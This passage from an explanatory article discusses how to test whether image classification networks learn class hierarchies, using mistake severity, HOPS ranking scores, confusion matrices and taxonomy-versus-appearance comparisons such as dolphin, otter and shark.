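The same network now gets 98 per cent of its answers wrong. These 980 mistakes have a total distance of 1,180, so the severity falls from 3.0 to 1.2.

The solution is to use the same rule for every network. Choosing the most probable class is the natural option because it doesn't use the tree, so any match between the answers and the tree has to come from the network and the photographs. The choice between this rule and CRM usually matters little for the top answer but much more for the ranking, so a tester who wants to know what a network has learned should evaluate the ranking given by the original probabilities, before applying CRM.

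Choosing the most probable class can also hide what a network has learned. For the blurred photograph, the top answer was "rose", although the two vehicles had more total probability than the two flowers. If the photograph showed a bus, "rose" would be the most severe mistake possible on that tree, even though the network gave the correct broad category more probability. Adding up the probabilities for each category would reveal this.

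### When the tree was part of the training

If a network trained with HXE, soft labels, HAFrame or Hier-COS makes mistakes near the true class in the hierarchy, the training has worked as intended. This doesn't show that the network learned the class relationships on its own, because the researchers supplied them.

A low severity after hierarchical training is evidence that the photographs contain enough information to support the tree's groupings. The test photographs are new to the network, so it must have learned visual features that place an unfamiliar husky near other dogs. Bertinetto and colleagues' results with random trees also show that hierarchical training doesn't guarantee this. But the result doesn't show that the network would have found the groupings on its own.

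A cross-entropy baseline gives better evidence of learned class relationships. In Garg and colleagues' iNaturalist-19 results, more than half of the baseline's mistakes stayed within the correct genus, although the network was trained without information about which species shared a genus.

CLIP is a less clear case. It learned from captions, and a caption such as "my dog in the snow" could describe a husky or a beagle. Many such captions would link the two breeds through the word "dog", even though nobody gave CLIP a class hierarchy. This may partly explain why, in the tests by Shi and colleagues, CLIP had a lower severity than more accurate networks trained only on ImageNet labels.

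A researcher could test whether hierarchical training teaches more than the supplied groupings by withholding part of the tree. For example, the training tree could omit 20 genera and attach their species directly to the root. If mistakes on those species were also milder than the baseline's, and no more numerous, the network would have learned something beyond the groupings it was given.

### The same severity with a different ranking

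Two networks can have the same mistake severity and still rank the other classes very differently. In Sani and Anand's CIFAR-100 results, HAF and HAFrame have almost identical accuracies and the same severity. But on HOPS, which measures how well a network orders all the classes, HAF scores 0.69 and HAFrame scores 0.92.

The contrast is even greater for two transformers on iNaturalist-19. Their severities are nearly equal, at 1.72 for the one trained with cross-entropy and 1.73 for the one trained with Hier-COS, but their HOPS scores are 0.53 and 0.98, respectively. If learning the tree means ranking all the classes by how closely they are related, severity reflects almost none of the difference between these networks.

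That definition may be too demanding. Most of the 1,010 species in iNaturalist-19 have almost no chance of being the right answer for a given photograph, and a network can separate birds from plants without ordering hundreds of unlikely species correctly. The networks with the highest HOPS also used the tree in training, so their good ranking comes partly from fitting that tree.

A HOPS of 0.53 is also hard to interpret without a chance level. On the four-class tree with two flowers and two vehicles, a random order scores 0.375 on average. The chance level for iNaturalist-19 will differ, but a tester could estimate it by scoring random orders. The most useful comparison for showing what a network learned unaided is between the cross-entropy baseline's HOPS and that chance level.

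### Comparing severity with the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and its cells count how often each combination occurs. Bilal Alsallakh and colleagues (2017) used one in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*. According to Brust and Denzler, they examined the confusions of a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found characteristics of the class hierarchy in them. If the classes are arranged in tree order, confusions between related classes form blocks along the diagonal. Severity reduces the same matrix to one number by multiplying each count by the height for that pair of classes and averaging over the mistakes. That makes networks easier to compare, but it hides whether the mild mistakes come from all parts of the tree or mainly from the dog classes. The full matrix keeps this detail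 but is very sparse, since a network that misclassifies 20 per cent of the 50,000 validation images can fill at most 10,000 of the 999,000 cells for mistakes. Neither the matrix nor the severity score shows whether a network confuses dog classes because they are related in the hierarchy or because they look alike.

### A stronger test

A stronger test would use networks from several cross-entropy training runs and take the most probable class as the prediction for each photograph. It would then compare each network's severity with the chance level for the classes it misclassified. This would show whether the mistakes follow the tree even without a hierarchical loss or decision rule.

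The next step is to score the same predictions on other trees, including one based on appearance. Trees of different shapes have different chance levels, so the tester could make the appearance tree by keeping the original tree's shape and rearranging the classes to put similar-looking ones close together. Both trees would then have the same mean height over all pairs of classes. If severity were lower on the original tree, the mistakes would follow the taxonomy more closely than the chosen measure of appearance. If it were lower on the appearance tree, resemblance would be the better explanation.

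The appearance tree should come from a method such as GIST that doesn't use class labels. Features from the tested network would make the comparison circular, and features from another classifier would already reflect training on labels. Because visual measures disagree so much, the tester should repeat the comparison with several of them. A tree that groups classes by their usual surroundings would also be a useful comparison.

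Shi and colleagues compared different trees as training targets rather than as scoring trees. They trained a new final layer on ResNet-18 features, using soft labels from WordNet or from trees they built by clustering the features of two other networks, AlexNet and Swin. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training target | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
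| No tree | 69.0 | 19.9 | 32.2 | 26.7 |
| WordNet | 66.4 | 19.9 | 32.9 | 27.2 |
| AlexNet features | 66.5 | 18.9 | 29.4 | 24.7 |
| Swin features | 66.8 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 25.9 |

WordNet did better than both feature-based trees on all three collections of unusual pictures, although slightly worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This suggests WordNet contains useful information about the classes that the clustered features lack. But its advantage over using no tree is at most 0.7 points here, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

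The most informative part of a stronger test would be class pairs where appearance and taxonomy disagree. CIFAR-100 includes dolphins, otters and sharks. A dolphin is more closely related to an otter, since both are mammals, but it looks more like a shark. For every dolphin photograph, including those the network classifies correctly, the tester would check whether the network gives a higher probability to "otter" or to "shark".

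Brust and Denzler's results suggest more test pairs, such as orchids and sunflowers, which are close in WordNet but look quite different. Among pairs that look similar but are far apart in WordNet, the strongest disagreements were between "forest" and several animals, which often appear against a forest background. These pairs would make poor tests because a photograph labeled "deer" may also show a forest, so "forest" may be a correct answer too. Cropping the photographs to the animal, as Deselaers and Ferrari did, would reduce this problem.

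If a network usually ranked "shark" above "otter", and also favoured the lookalike in other pairs where resemblance conflicts with the hierarchy, resemblance would be the best explanation for its mild mistakes elsewhere. Ranking "otter" higher would count against that explanation, although the network might still be using a visual similarity that the tester hadn't measured. Comparing CLIP with a network trained only on labelled photographs would also help show whether training on captions makes a difference.

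The tester should choose the pairs before seeing the network's predictions. The pairs should cover many classes, because a result for dolphins alone would reveal little about the rest of the hierarchy.
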